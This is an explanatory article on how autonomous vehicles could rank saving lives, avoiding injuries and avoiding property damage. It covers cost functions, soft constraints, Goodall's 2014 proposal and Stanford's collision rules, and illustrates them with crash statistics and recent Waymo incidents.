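# Saving lives, avoiding injuries and avoiding property damage as ranked rules for autonomous vehicles

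## The three values and how an autonomous vehicle chooses a manoeuvre

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and chooses manoeuvres itself, at least in some conditions. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what its software should protect. Most proposals start from three values: saving lives, avoiding injuries and avoiding property damage, in that order. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, also describes its mission as reducing deaths, injuries and property damage from crashes. Rakow and Schwammberger (2023), in *Brake or Drive*, name much the same three values for autonomous traffic agents, the decision-making systems that act in regulated traffic. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan write in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, "Everyone agrees that autonomous cars ought to save lives." Fatal crashes are a small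 share of the total, though. *Quick Facts 2024* gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes in the United States that year, of which 36,297, or about one in 170, were fatal and the rest caused only injuries or property damage.

A car is travelling at 40 km/h down a residential street with parked cars on both sides when a child runs out eight metres ahead. With hard braking on a dry road, and a fifth of a second before the brakes take effect, the car needs about ten metres to stop, so it would still be moving at roughly 20 km/h when it reached the child. On the right, a gap between the parked cars leads to a garden fence. If the car brakes and steers into the fence, it misses the child but damages the fence.

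Few people would hesitate to hit a fence to avoid hitting a person. A human driver makes that choice in the moment, but an automated vehicle acts on logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier, as Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. Those programmers had to decide whether the car may hit an object to spare a person, how certain the software's identification of a child in the road must be, how much danger to a passenger is acceptable, and whether the car may leave its lane at all. That last question is still disputed. In Austin in 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi swerved around a person who had fallen off a scooter into the road, as FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* shows. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that braking in a straight line is always the less risky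 choice, given how tyres grip and how little information the car has. If that is right, the choice to swerve into a fence should rarely arise.

### From sensors to a trajectory

The software reaches its choice by running a loop several times a second: perceive, predict, generate some options, pick one.

An autonomous vehicle combines several kinds of sensor to perceive its surroundings. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (a laser scanner) captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The software merges these readings into objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "car".

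The vehicle then predicts where each object will go. The child might stop, keep running or turn back, and a planner that assumes only one of these can be wrong. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) therefore samples many possible futures, assigns a probability to each, and evaluates its plan against all of them.

The vehicle then produces trajectories, which are planned paths with speeds. "Steer right while braking hard" and "steer right while braking gently" are different trajectories even if they follow the same line on the ground. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the conventional three-stage method for producing them. The first stage finds the route to the destination, the second picks a behaviour, such as overtaking or waiting, and the third turns that behaviour into a path the vehicle can physically drive.

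In practice the stages have begun to merge. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) finds machine learning used both as the main planner and as an aid to prediction, sampling and cost tuning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, while a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. A learned planner may have no explicit rule that ranks a child above a fence. Any ranking of the three values must then come from the driving examples, rewards and penalties used in training, and from which trajectories the verification layer rejects.

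### Costs, constraints and dilemmas

A planner usually compares possible trajectories with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and tries to make that number as small as possible. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a simple one that adds a penalty for straying from the desired path to a penalty for changing the steering angle, each multiplied by a weight. A heavier steering weight makes the ride smoother but lets the car stray further from the path. Recent planners use cost functions with more terms but the same structure. The one in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* weights comfort, efficiency and safety.

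Gerdes and Thornton advise against putting the child into the same formula with an enormous weight. When one weight is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. A weight also implies that enough smooth steering could justify hitting a pedestrian, which nobody wants. Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat avoiding the pedestrian as a constraint that every trajectory must satisfy. The planner rules out every trajectory that hits someone, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest total penalty. Waymo's checking layer, for example, currently tests each proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail.

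If the car in the street scene is forbidden to hit people, hit objects or leave its lane, every trajectory breaks a rule. In the sense that matters for ethics, a dilemma is a situation in which every available trajectory harms or endangers something that the rules protect. Gerdes and Thornton use the word more broadly, for any case in which no combination of steering and braking satisfies all the constraints. Their definition includes much milder conflicts, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to avoid another vehicle, and they note that these are far more common than deadly ones.

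The car must still act when no trajectory satisfies every constraint. Engineers usually handle this with a soft constraint, which holds in normal conditions but which the planner may break in such cases, for a very large penalty. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car that finds an obstacle blocking its lane, and show that its behaviour depends entirely on how the engineers wrote the lane rule. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. If they are soft, the car goes round, using the opposite lane where passing is legal and nobody is coming, or the shoulder where that is safer.

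### Value, rank and measure

Discussions of the three values tend to conflate three separate questions: which values count, how they are ranked, and how a computer measures each one from sensor data.

Two manufacturers can agree on the values and their order but measure them differently. One might treat any contact with a pedestrian as a threat to life and any contact with an object as property damage, while the other estimates the chance of death from impact speed and angle. Their cars would behave differently in the same street, yet a regulator who had approved "lives, then injuries, then property" would have approved both. Measurement is also the weakest part of the engineering. Gerdes and Thornton argue that a vehicle can sort objects into types fairly well, but that its sensors may miss a person's posture or orientation, which makes detailed injury calculations doubtful. Rakow and Schwammberger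 argue more generally that traffic rules mostly rely on things a driver can see or read off a sign, whereas an aim like saving the most lives requires knowing how many lives each option would save.

As for the order, there are two main ways to build one, and a small example separates them:

- Trajectory A: nobody dies, one person gets a bruised arm, nothing breaks.
- Trajectory B: nobody dies, nobody is hurt, the car wrecks €200,000 worth of equipment.

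In a strict ranking, which mathematicians call lexicographic, no gain on a lower value can make up for any loss on a higher one. As in alphabetical order, later comparisons matter only when earlier ones tie. Manoeuvres A and B cause equal numbers of deaths, so the planner compares injuries and chooses B, which causes fewer, even if B would cause €200 million in property damage. A weighted sum instead converts all harms to one scale and adds them, so enough lesser harm can outweigh a greater one. If the bruise caused by A is valued at €20,000, the sum clearly favours A. If it is valued at €300,000, the sum favours B, but more expensive equipment in B's path could reverse that result.

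According to Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, weighted sums are more common than strict rankings in motion planning because they fit easily into standard software. But the weights are hard to find because they depend on the scenario, people misread them, and they need a great deal of tuning. A strict ranking is easy to state but hard to compute, because in general no formula can reduce it to a single number without losing the order. The usual workaround is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each rank.

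Halder and colleagues get around this by rounding each kind of rule violation to one of a limited number of steps. They then give each rank its own digits in one long number, with the most important on the left. Any three-digit number that starts with 1 is smaller than any that starts with 2, whatever the other two digits are. In their example of a broken-down car blocking the lane, the trajectory that collides comes last regardless of its other merits, and among those that get past with similar progress, the one that returns to its lane comes first.

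The rounding also creates ties. Without it, two trajectories would almost never score exactly the same on the top value, so the planner would hardly ever use the values below it.

### Where the order stops being obvious

When outcomes are certain, the order of the three values hardly needs defending. A vehicle should hit a fence rather than a child, for example. Most trajectories kill nobody, so they tie on deaths, and most of those also tie on injuries, so the vehicle chooses between them by property damage. Three complications make real cases harder.

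The most pervasive problem is uncertainty. The planner compares chances of harm, and for each it needs both a probability and a severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be. Goodall regards the possible outcomes and their probabilities as the technically hard part and severity as the morally hard part. Strict ranking works badly under uncertainty. Suppose one trajectory is certain to scrape a parked van, and another misses the van but carries a one-in-a-billion greater chance of killing someone. A vehicle that strictly ranks those chances will always scrape the van. A weighted sum avoids that result, but it requires setting an exchange rate between lives and property damage.

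Hitting an object can also be dangerous. In the United States, 7,979 people died in 2024 in crashes where the worst impact was with a fixed object, about 20% of all road deaths, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). Trees accounted for 43% of these deaths and utility poles for 11%. Fences accounted for 186 deaths. These counts leave out every crash that people survived, and 43% of the deaths happened on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, so they are a poor guide to the risk of hitting a garden fence slowly. Still, a vehicle can't assume that hitting an object will damage only property, and the risk of hitting a tree at speed belongs under saving lives.

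The ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts within a single value. If there were a second child behind the fence, both options would threaten a life. The same problem arises when protecting passengers' lives conflicts with protecting the lives of people outside the car. Gerdes and Thornton observe that a car built mainly to protect its occupants might put little weight on pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian generally injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle. Such a car could still follow the rule "lives first", depending on whose lives its designers meant.

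### Unavoidable crashes and ordinary driving

Crashes that no planner can avoid are rare, but they will happen. Goodall's example is a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even perfect sensors would not help. But much of an autonomous vehicle's effect on people's safety comes from the speed, following distance and lane position it chooses before a crash becomes unavoidable. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recalls that when he joined a group of engineers at Stanford, the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk, though he had expected to discuss whose life a car should save.

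The street scene shows why that was a sensible use of their time. At 30 km/h instead of 40, the same car stops in about six metres, two metres short of the child, so there is no need to consider the fence.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off. The child had minor injuries. According to a preliminary report by US accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child was nine and the car was unoccupied. Waymo said the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact and that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph (The Washington Times, 2026). That comparison comes from Waymo's own model and does not address whether the car should have approached differently. NHTSA opened a federal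 investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Obeying a speed limit would not fully settle that question because, as Rakow and Schwammberger note, a limit does not determine what speed a driver should choose below it.

Ordinary driving choices also move risk from one person to another. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan points out that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can change the risk to cyclists relative to passengers. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured the effect in 683 simulated traffic scenarios, none of which involved a choice between hitting a child and hitting a fence. They defined risk as the expected severity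 of a collision, and compared a planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk with one that balanced the risks of everybody around it. At one T-junction the first planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the second stopped and let it pass. Across the scenarios, the balancing planner increased the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's intentions.

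Strict ranking could prevent even ordinary driving. Goodall remarks that if a rule never to injure a human were applied literally, a car might not shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of hurting someone. Every trip puts lives at some small risk for the sake of transport, which is not one of the three values, and engineers set the amount of risk when they choose the car's speeds and distances.

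## Noah Goodall's 2014 proposal: death is worse than injury, injury worse than property damage

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, wrote *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* when nobody seemed to have published anything on how a highly automated vehicle should crash. The paper argues that such vehicles will almost certainly crash, that some of their decisions before a crash will be moral, and that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software. Goodall proposed starting with the few rules that almost everyone accepts and leaving the harder questions for later.

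### Why a perfect vehicle would still crash

The first claim doesn't depend on software bugs or bad sensors. Roboticists speak of an "inevitable collision state", a position and speed from which every possible movement ends in a collision. A robot can check that its planned path never enters such a state, but only if it knows what everything around it will do. On a road, it can only estimate other people's likely behavior and avoid the riskier situations.

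The car can't treat every possible threat as a real one either. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) gives the example of a "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks just like the start of a rear-end crash, but a car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous.

Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, is more hopeful. Its rules include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the company's Shai Shalev-Shwartz says no accidents would happen if all drivers, human or automated, obeyed these rules. But deer and children don't obey them. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000, along with 73,000 involving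 pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists.

The crash record fits Goodall's view. According to an analysis cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), in most crashes during California's early tests, from 2014 to 2017, another driver hit the automated vehicle from behind, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. These crashes were much like Goodall's example of the car boxed in at a red light. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting in a queue in San Francisco, in the middle of three lanes according to the company's report to NHTSA, when an SUV hit the car behind it at extreme speed. The crash killed a passenger in another of the six vehicles struck. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that it was the first fatal collision in the country to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

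In 2014 Goodall could fairly say that nobody had shown automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. There is now good evidence that one fleet is. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* found that driverless Waymos had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but other drivers rear-ended them only 40% less often. Better software can remove most of a vehicle's own mistakes, but it does much less to prevent crashes caused by other drivers.

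Handing control to a human at the last moment wouldn't help. American highway designers allow drivers 200 to 400 metres to notice and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, which Goodall converts to 7 to 14 seconds. Few emergencies last that long, so the computer will usually still be driving when the car crashes.

### The bus on the bridge

Goodall illustrates the choice with an automated car on a two-lane bridge. An oncoming bus veers into its lane, and the car has three options. It can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. This avoids a crash only if the bus returns to its lane, which is unlikely because it has drifted so far. If the bus doesn't return, the two vehicles clip each other at the corner, which is more likely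 to injure people than a full frontal collision.

Gurney (2016) notes in *Crashing into the Unknown* that the example came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose 2012 version in The New Yorker had forty children on the bus. It has since become a standard example in the debate over whether such cases could really happen. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* cites Goodall's version among the plausible ones.

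To compare the options, Goodall proposes what the paper calls a primitive formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X stands for the possible outcomes of one trajectory, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the chance of that outcome if the car takes the trajectory. The car multiplies each severity by its probability, adds the results, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Goodall gives no numbers, so the severities and probabilities below are invented.

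| Trajectory | Possible outcomes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve off the bridge | Severe one-vehicle crash, certain | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate two-vehicle crash, certain | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Squeeze past on the right | Severe two-vehicle crash, 80%; no crash, 20% | 150 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 | 120 |

With these numbers, the car hits the bus. If the bus had more than a 60% chance of correcting itself, squeezing past would be the best option. Better sensors and more crash data would improve the estimate of that chance, so this part of the problem is a hard but ordinary engineering task.

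If the bus is full, the programmer might raise the severity of a head-on crash from 60 to 130 to count all the likely injuries. That would also raise the expected harm of squeezing past, and the car would drive off the bridge with its passenger inside. The speeds and probabilities would be the same. The car would act differently because the programmer had decided how many injured bus passengers are as bad as one very badly hurt car passenger, and no crash test can show whether that decision is right. Goodall asks whether it should matter if the bus carries nobody, one person or three, and whether they are children, and someone has to answer before the formula can be used.

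### Three rules, a tie-breaker and a fallback

The first of Goodall's three phases avoids setting most of those severities. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on a public set of rules based on widely shared ideas. The paper gives three examples: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users should be protected above all.

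Ranking harms works better than forbidding them. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids robots from injuring humans, which could keep a car from leaving its driveway. Goodall points out that this rule would also stop a car from braking hard, because hard braking can give passengers whiplash. A car that treats death as worse than injury can brake hard to prevent a fatal crash.

In the bridge case, the ranking also gives a more consistent answer than the formula. If "severe" means that somebody dies and "moderate" means that people are hurt, a strict ranking requires the car to hit the bus however many people are on it, because no number of injuries outweighs a death. But this assumes that a moderate crash with forty people on board won't kill any of them.

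It is unclear whether Goodall meant the ranking to be strict. The first phase is supposed to "minimize global damage", which sounds like adding up all the harm. But Goodall also calls for a separate safety metric for cases that the rules leave open, such as two options with similar injuries. This makes most sense if the vehicle applies the rules first and uses the metric only when they don't settle the choice.

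The rule about vulnerable users is harder to fit into the ranking because it ranks people, while the other two rank harms. If a car must either knock a cyclist into a hedge, bruising them, or hit a wall and break its passenger's leg, "protect vulnerable users foremost" favours the cyclist. Considering only the severity of the injuries would favour the passenger. Goodall doesn't say which should take priority. Gerdes and Thornton later put the people most at risk first in their collision rules.

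Where the rules conflict, don't cover the case, or leave the right action uncertain, Goodall's car should "brake and evade". Only the evading is controversial. Goodall notes that at highway speeds it often works better to swerve while braking, or even to swerve and accelerate. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve around a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even though Lawlor accepts that one should divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The fallback also has a problem in the bridge case, where the only way to evade the bus and stay on the bridge is to squeeze past on the right, the worst of the three options in the table.

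### Learning within the rules

Rules written by people will always miss something, so Goodall's second phase adds machine learning. People would watch simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes and, without time pressure, score the possible actions as more or less ethical. A neural network would learn from these scores how to act in situations the first-phase rules don't cover, but those rules would still limit what it could choose.

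The boundaries matter because a network that copies drivers may learn to push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to protect its own. A carmaker also has a commercial reason to favour its own passengers, and could hide that preference in a network where nobody would find it without years of crash data. Gurney gives an example of what such a preference could do. A car's brakes fail in a supermarket car park, with a baby carriage ahead, a loaded shopping cart to the left and the shop to the right. Software designed to protect only the car and its occupants would hit the carriage, because it is the softest of the three. Any version of Goodall's three rules would steer the car into the shopping cart.

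In the third phase, the vehicle would generate explanations of its decisions in ordinary language, so that investigators could learn why it crashed the way it did and correct its behavior. Goodall compares the scheme to raising a child, in which parents set limits before the child can reason about them.

The second phase of Goodall's proposal needed software that didn't exist in 2014. Waymo's pairing of a learned planner with a separate checking layer is similar, but Goodall wanted the boundaries on the learned system to be moral rules.

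### The cheaper car, the safer car and the rider with a helmet

Goodall objects to comparing deaths, injuries and property damage by pricing them all in money, using insurers' estimates. He argues that a car minimising the total cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. In a severe crash, it would hit the one with the better safety rating, and it would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because brain injuries are expensive. It would therefore put people at greater risk for having paid for their own safety.

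A strict ranking removes part of the first problem. Suppose a car must hit either a new saloon, causing €40,000 of damage and no injuries, or an old hatchback, causing €3,000 of damage and breaking the driver's wrist. If the software prices the wrist at €20,000, hitting the hatchback costs less, at €23,000. Under a strict ranking, the car hits the saloon, however expensive the damage, because avoiding injury comes first. If neither crash would hurt anyone, the car hits the hatchback under either method, since only property damage is left to compare. That seems tolerable for a dented door, although owners of old cars might reasonably complain if it kept happening to them.

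The other two objections still apply, because they weren't about money. Gurney cites official figures that helmets cut a rider's risk of death by at least 22% and of brain injury by at least 41%. A car that puts saving lives first therefore has a reason to hit a rider wearing a helmet rather than one without. Strict ranking makes this problem worse, because even the slightest difference in the risk of death decides which rider the car hits.

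The same reasoning applies to age and gender. Goodall cites research showing that when two drivers are in the same crash, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car with facial recognition could therefore save lives on average by steering towards young men. Most people would find that disturbing, and Gurney notes that the engineers' professional code forbids discrimination by age or gender.

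It is unclear which car is the "safer" one to hit. Gurney compares a 2015 Mercedes E-Class with a 2011 Jeep Liberty, each carrying only its driver. The Mercedes has the better safety ratings, so by that measure an autonomous car should hit the Mercedes. But the Jeep is bigger, may take the impact better and is cheaper to repair, which are reasons to hit the Jeep instead. If the autonomous car is protecting its own occupants, it should hit the Mercedes, which is the smaller vehicle.

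The simplest remedy is to forbid the software to use such information. If an unhelmeted rider would have a 50% chance of dying, a helmeted one would have about 39%. If a car ignored helmets and hit each equally often, the average risk of death would be 44.5%, which is 5.5 percentage points higher than if it always hit the helmeted rider. Cars will very seldom have to choose between two motorcyclists, so this added risk seems acceptable to avoid penalising people who protect themselves. But Goodall suggests breaking ties by starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and in choosing organ recipients. Those can depend on age, so they could reintroduce the kind of information the remedy forbids.

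### Taking a hit for someone else

Goodall's *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) asks whether an automated car should let itself be hit to protect someone else. In the paper's example, the car has stopped for a pedestrian on a crosswalk when it detects a distracted driver approaching from behind at 30 mph. It has room to pull into the next lane and avoid the collision, but the other driver may then hit the pedestrian. If it stays, it absorbs much of the impact.

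Mobileye's rule is that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so "without causing another one". That doesn't settle the case, because people will disagree about whether a car that gets out of the way has caused a crash that follows. American common law mostly allows the car to move, because it imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, with exceptions including lifeguards, parents and people who created the danger. Many countries in Europe and Latin America do penalise people who fail to help.

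Under the ranking of the three values, an empty car should clearly stay and be wrecked, because moving would put a pedestrian's life at risk to save the owner's property. The car should also stay if it has a passenger who risks whiplash. Goodall then supposes that the impact would leave the passenger quadriplegic. A utilitarian car, which minimises total harm, would still stay, and Goodall counts this against utilitarianism because most people would find it unacceptable. A strict ranking has the same problem, since it places the pedestrian's possible death above the passenger's paralysis, which counts as an injury. Under the ranking, the car must stay even if the pedestrian has only a small chance of being killed, whereas a utilitarian car might then move.

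Ethical theories based on duties and rights would limit what a passenger has to bear, but Goodall finds that nobody has specified the limit. Radiation protection may offer a model. Goodall notes that regulators in that field try to minimize total harm but also cap the dose any one person may receive. A car could likewise accept damage to itself and minor injuries to its passengers to protect a stranger, up to a fixed level of risk.

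Goodall also asks whether a car already in the next lane should drive into the distracted driver's path to protect the pedestrian. The ranking doesn't distinguish this from staying put, because it compares only the resulting harm. Many people would see a difference between refusing to move and deliberately causing a collision. A car used as a shield could also be pushed into the pedestrian, just as the impact in the real crash that inspired the example pushed the stopped car into the one in front.

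Even if a law required cars to take such hits, a manufacturer could quietly make its software a little more protective of its own customers. It couldn't advertise this, but the model might get a reputation for it. Because this would be hard to prove from the code, Goodall suggests that governments or the industry may need to test how the cars behave.

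## Stanford's three collision rules: people on foot or bicycle, then vehicles, then objects

Goodall's ranking compares how badly people would be hurt, so a car that follows it has to predict injuries. Gerdes and Thornton, two engineers at Stanford, doubted that a car could do this and instead ranked the things it might hit. The car's first priority is to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else. In their chapter, they also explain how to build such an order into the software that steers and brakes the car, which Goodall did not attempt in his paper.

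### Consequences as costs, duties as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton begin by comparing control engineering with moral philosophy. A consequentialist judges an action by its results, much as a controller with a cost function picks the steering and braking with the lowest total cost. A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and a constraint similarly excludes a trajectory however low its cost.

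Written out, their cost function for following a path is:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the predicted distance between the car and its desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum adds up the squares of these distances over the next few moments. The second adds up every change in the steering angle, because jerky steering is uncomfortable and wears out the machinery. C₁ and C₂ are the weights.

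Suppose the car has drifted off its path and can return gently or sharply. The squared errors add up to 0.14 on the gentle return and 0.01 on the sharp one, while the steering changes by a total of 2 degrees and 6 degrees respectively. If C₁ is 100 and C₂ is 1, the weighted total is 16 for the gentle return and 7 for the sharp one, so the car returns sharply. If the engineer raises C₂ to 5, the totals become 24 and 31, and the car returns gently.

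Weights can also reflect a vehicle's purpose. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on passenger comfort, while an ambulance might keep a wider margin around pedestrians. But they reject putting all of a car's ethics into one cost function that adds up property damage, injuries and deaths. The car would need enormous amounts of information about everything around it, and a laser scanner gives a much poorer picture of a street than a driver's eyes do.

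### Why "collision" replaces "harm"

The three rules follow the form of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which each law gives way to the ones above it:

1. The car must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It must not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.
3. It must not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would mean hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle.

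To obey Asimov's first law, which forbids harming humans, a robot has to know what will cause harm. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures before deciding which to save. Gerdes and Thornton think that ability would be much harder to build than the automated vehicle itself. Their rules only require the car to sort objects into classes, which they considered possible with the sensors of the time, though with some mistakes.

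Basing the rules on collisions instead of harm also narrows what the car is responsible for. In Goodall's example, a car is stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian when a distracted driver approaches from behind. Under the ranking of the three values, the car would have to stay and shield the pedestrian. Under the collision rules it may pull out of the way, because any crash that followed would be between the other driver and the pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton say that a car should not have to sacrifice itself in an accident that would otherwise not involve it. They concede in a footnote that a car that avoids one crash might make another unavoidable for other vehicles, and suggest that communication between vehicles and well-chosen constraints could prevent this. Communication wouldn't help much if the other driver was distracted, as in Goodall's example.

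### How soft constraints enforce the order

If the car can avoid everything, it obeys all three rules. The order matters only when every trajectory hits something. The software then needs a controlled way to break a rule.

Engineers provide one by adding a slack variable, ε, to the constraint. *Representing the Unknown* (2018) uses this form to limit how far a car strays from its reference path on one side:

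e(k) ≤ e_max(k) + ε

The planner chooses ε along with the steering, and any ε above zero adds a penalty. If some trajectory stays within the limit, the planner can leave ε at zero. If none does, it searches for the trajectory that exceeds the limit with the smallest penalty. Engineers can also cap ε or leave some constraints hard. The planner in *Representing the Unknown* treats solid lane lines as hard constraints.

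Gerdes and Thornton give each collision rule its own slack, with a heavier penalty for the more important rules. In symbols, the planner might minimise

J + W_p ε_p + W_v ε_v + W_o ε_o

where the letters p, v and o stand for people on foot or bicycle, vehicles and objects, and W_p is the largest weight and W_o the smallest. In the street scene with the child and the fence, let each ε be the distance by which the planned path cuts into the space that something occupies. The table uses invented weights of 1,000,000 per metre for the child, 10,000 for a parked car and 100 for the fence.

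| Trajectory | Overlap | Path and steering cost | Collision penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | Child, 0.5 m | 5 | 500,000 | 500,005 |
| Brake and steer left | Parked car, 0.8 m | 30 | 8,000 | 8,030 |
| Brake and steer right | Fence, 1.2 m | 40 | 120 | 160 |

The car hits the fence. If a parked van filled the gap in front of the fence, the car would hit one of the parked vehicles.

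This is still a weighted sum, so the order is not strict. Suppose the fence is out of reach and the straight path cuts only 5 millimetres into the child's space. The penalty for touching the child is then 5,000, less than the 8,000 for hitting the parked car, so the autonomous car brakes straight ahead. Small violations do occur in practice. In one scenario in *Representing the Unknown*, the car slightly exceeded the soft limits beside an area it couldn't see into.

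The engineer could raise the child's weight to a billion per metre, but this would make the calculation badly conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in its inputs can cause large changes in its answer. If the sensors' estimate of the child's position shifted by a centimetre, the cost could change by ten million, while the path and steering terms total at most 40. The best steering command might jump from one extreme to the other as the estimate fluctuated. A computer that keeps about seven significant digits would also round 1,000,000,005 and 1,000,000,030 to the same number, losing the difference between smooth and rough steering.

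Gerdes and Thornton compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God is so great that it outweighs every other consideration. Soft constraints reduce the difficulty because the slack is zero in ordinary driving, so the penalties add nothing. But in an unavoidable crash the large weights take effect again, and engineers must balance strict ranking against numerical stability unless they solve a separate problem for each rank.

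### Traffic law and the blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton considered adding a fourth rule, that the car must obey traffic law except where this conflicts with the three collision rules. This would let a car cross a line on the road to save a life. But they doubted whether traffic laws should be constraints, because human drivers don't treat them that way. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed speed limits by a few miles per hour and cross a double yellow line, which forbids passing in the United States, to get around a double-parked car. Google had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggested treating the collision rules as constraints and traffic laws as costs.

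In their simulation of a blocked lane, the car can get past only if the lane boundaries are soft, and the penalty for crossing each line determines which way it goes. In a passing zone, the engineer sets a low penalty for crossing the centre line, while the constraint against hitting vehicles still keeps the car out of the way of oncoming traffic. Where poor visibility makes passing dangerous, the penalty stays high and the car can use the shoulder instead, either at speed or only after stopping.

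The Stanford group then tested this on a real car. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, using a controller that repeatedly predicts the car's motion and re-plans its steering. Thornton varied the balance between following the path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law. A video from the group, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars*, describes three results. The car can stop behind the obstacle, pass very close to the obstacle while crossing the line as little as possible, or move well into the oncoming lane and leave plenty of room. Passing close breaks the law least, but New Atlas reported that Thornton called it "very uncomfortable" for the passenger. It may also leave less room for error, which is a reason not to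 assume that the smallest violation is best.

A later set of tests used a crosswalk partly hidden from the car. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) had the car continuously estimate the probability that a pedestrian was crossing. They calculated in advance the best acceleration or braking for each probability, then tested the controller on an experimental car on a closed course. Both sets of tests show that an actual car can make these trade-offs in real time. They provide little evidence about the order of the three collision rules, which matters only when the car has to hit something.

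### Trees, parked cars and slow contact

The main weakness of the rules is that they rank collisions by what the car hits, which is a poor guide to how badly anyone is hurt. They require a car to hit a tree at 90 km/h, which can kill everyone inside, rather than touch a pedestrian's leg at walking pace, which may leave no mark.

Crashes into fixed objects killed 7,979 people in the United States in 2024, according to IIHS, which used federal crash records. Of those people, 93% died in crashes involving only one vehicle, and 2,034 died on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Angle collisions, the deadliest kind of collision between motor vehicles, killed about 8,400 people that year, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*. Fixed-object crashes killed nearly as many, although the Stanford rules rank hitting an object as the least serious kind of crash.

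These totals exaggerate the danger for an automated car. Of the drivers killed in fixed-object crashes, 42% had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, and many drivers leave the road because they are speeding or asleep. An automated car that braked hard before leaving its lane would usually hit a tree more slowly than these drivers did. Still, the rules do not distinguish between a tree and a hedge.

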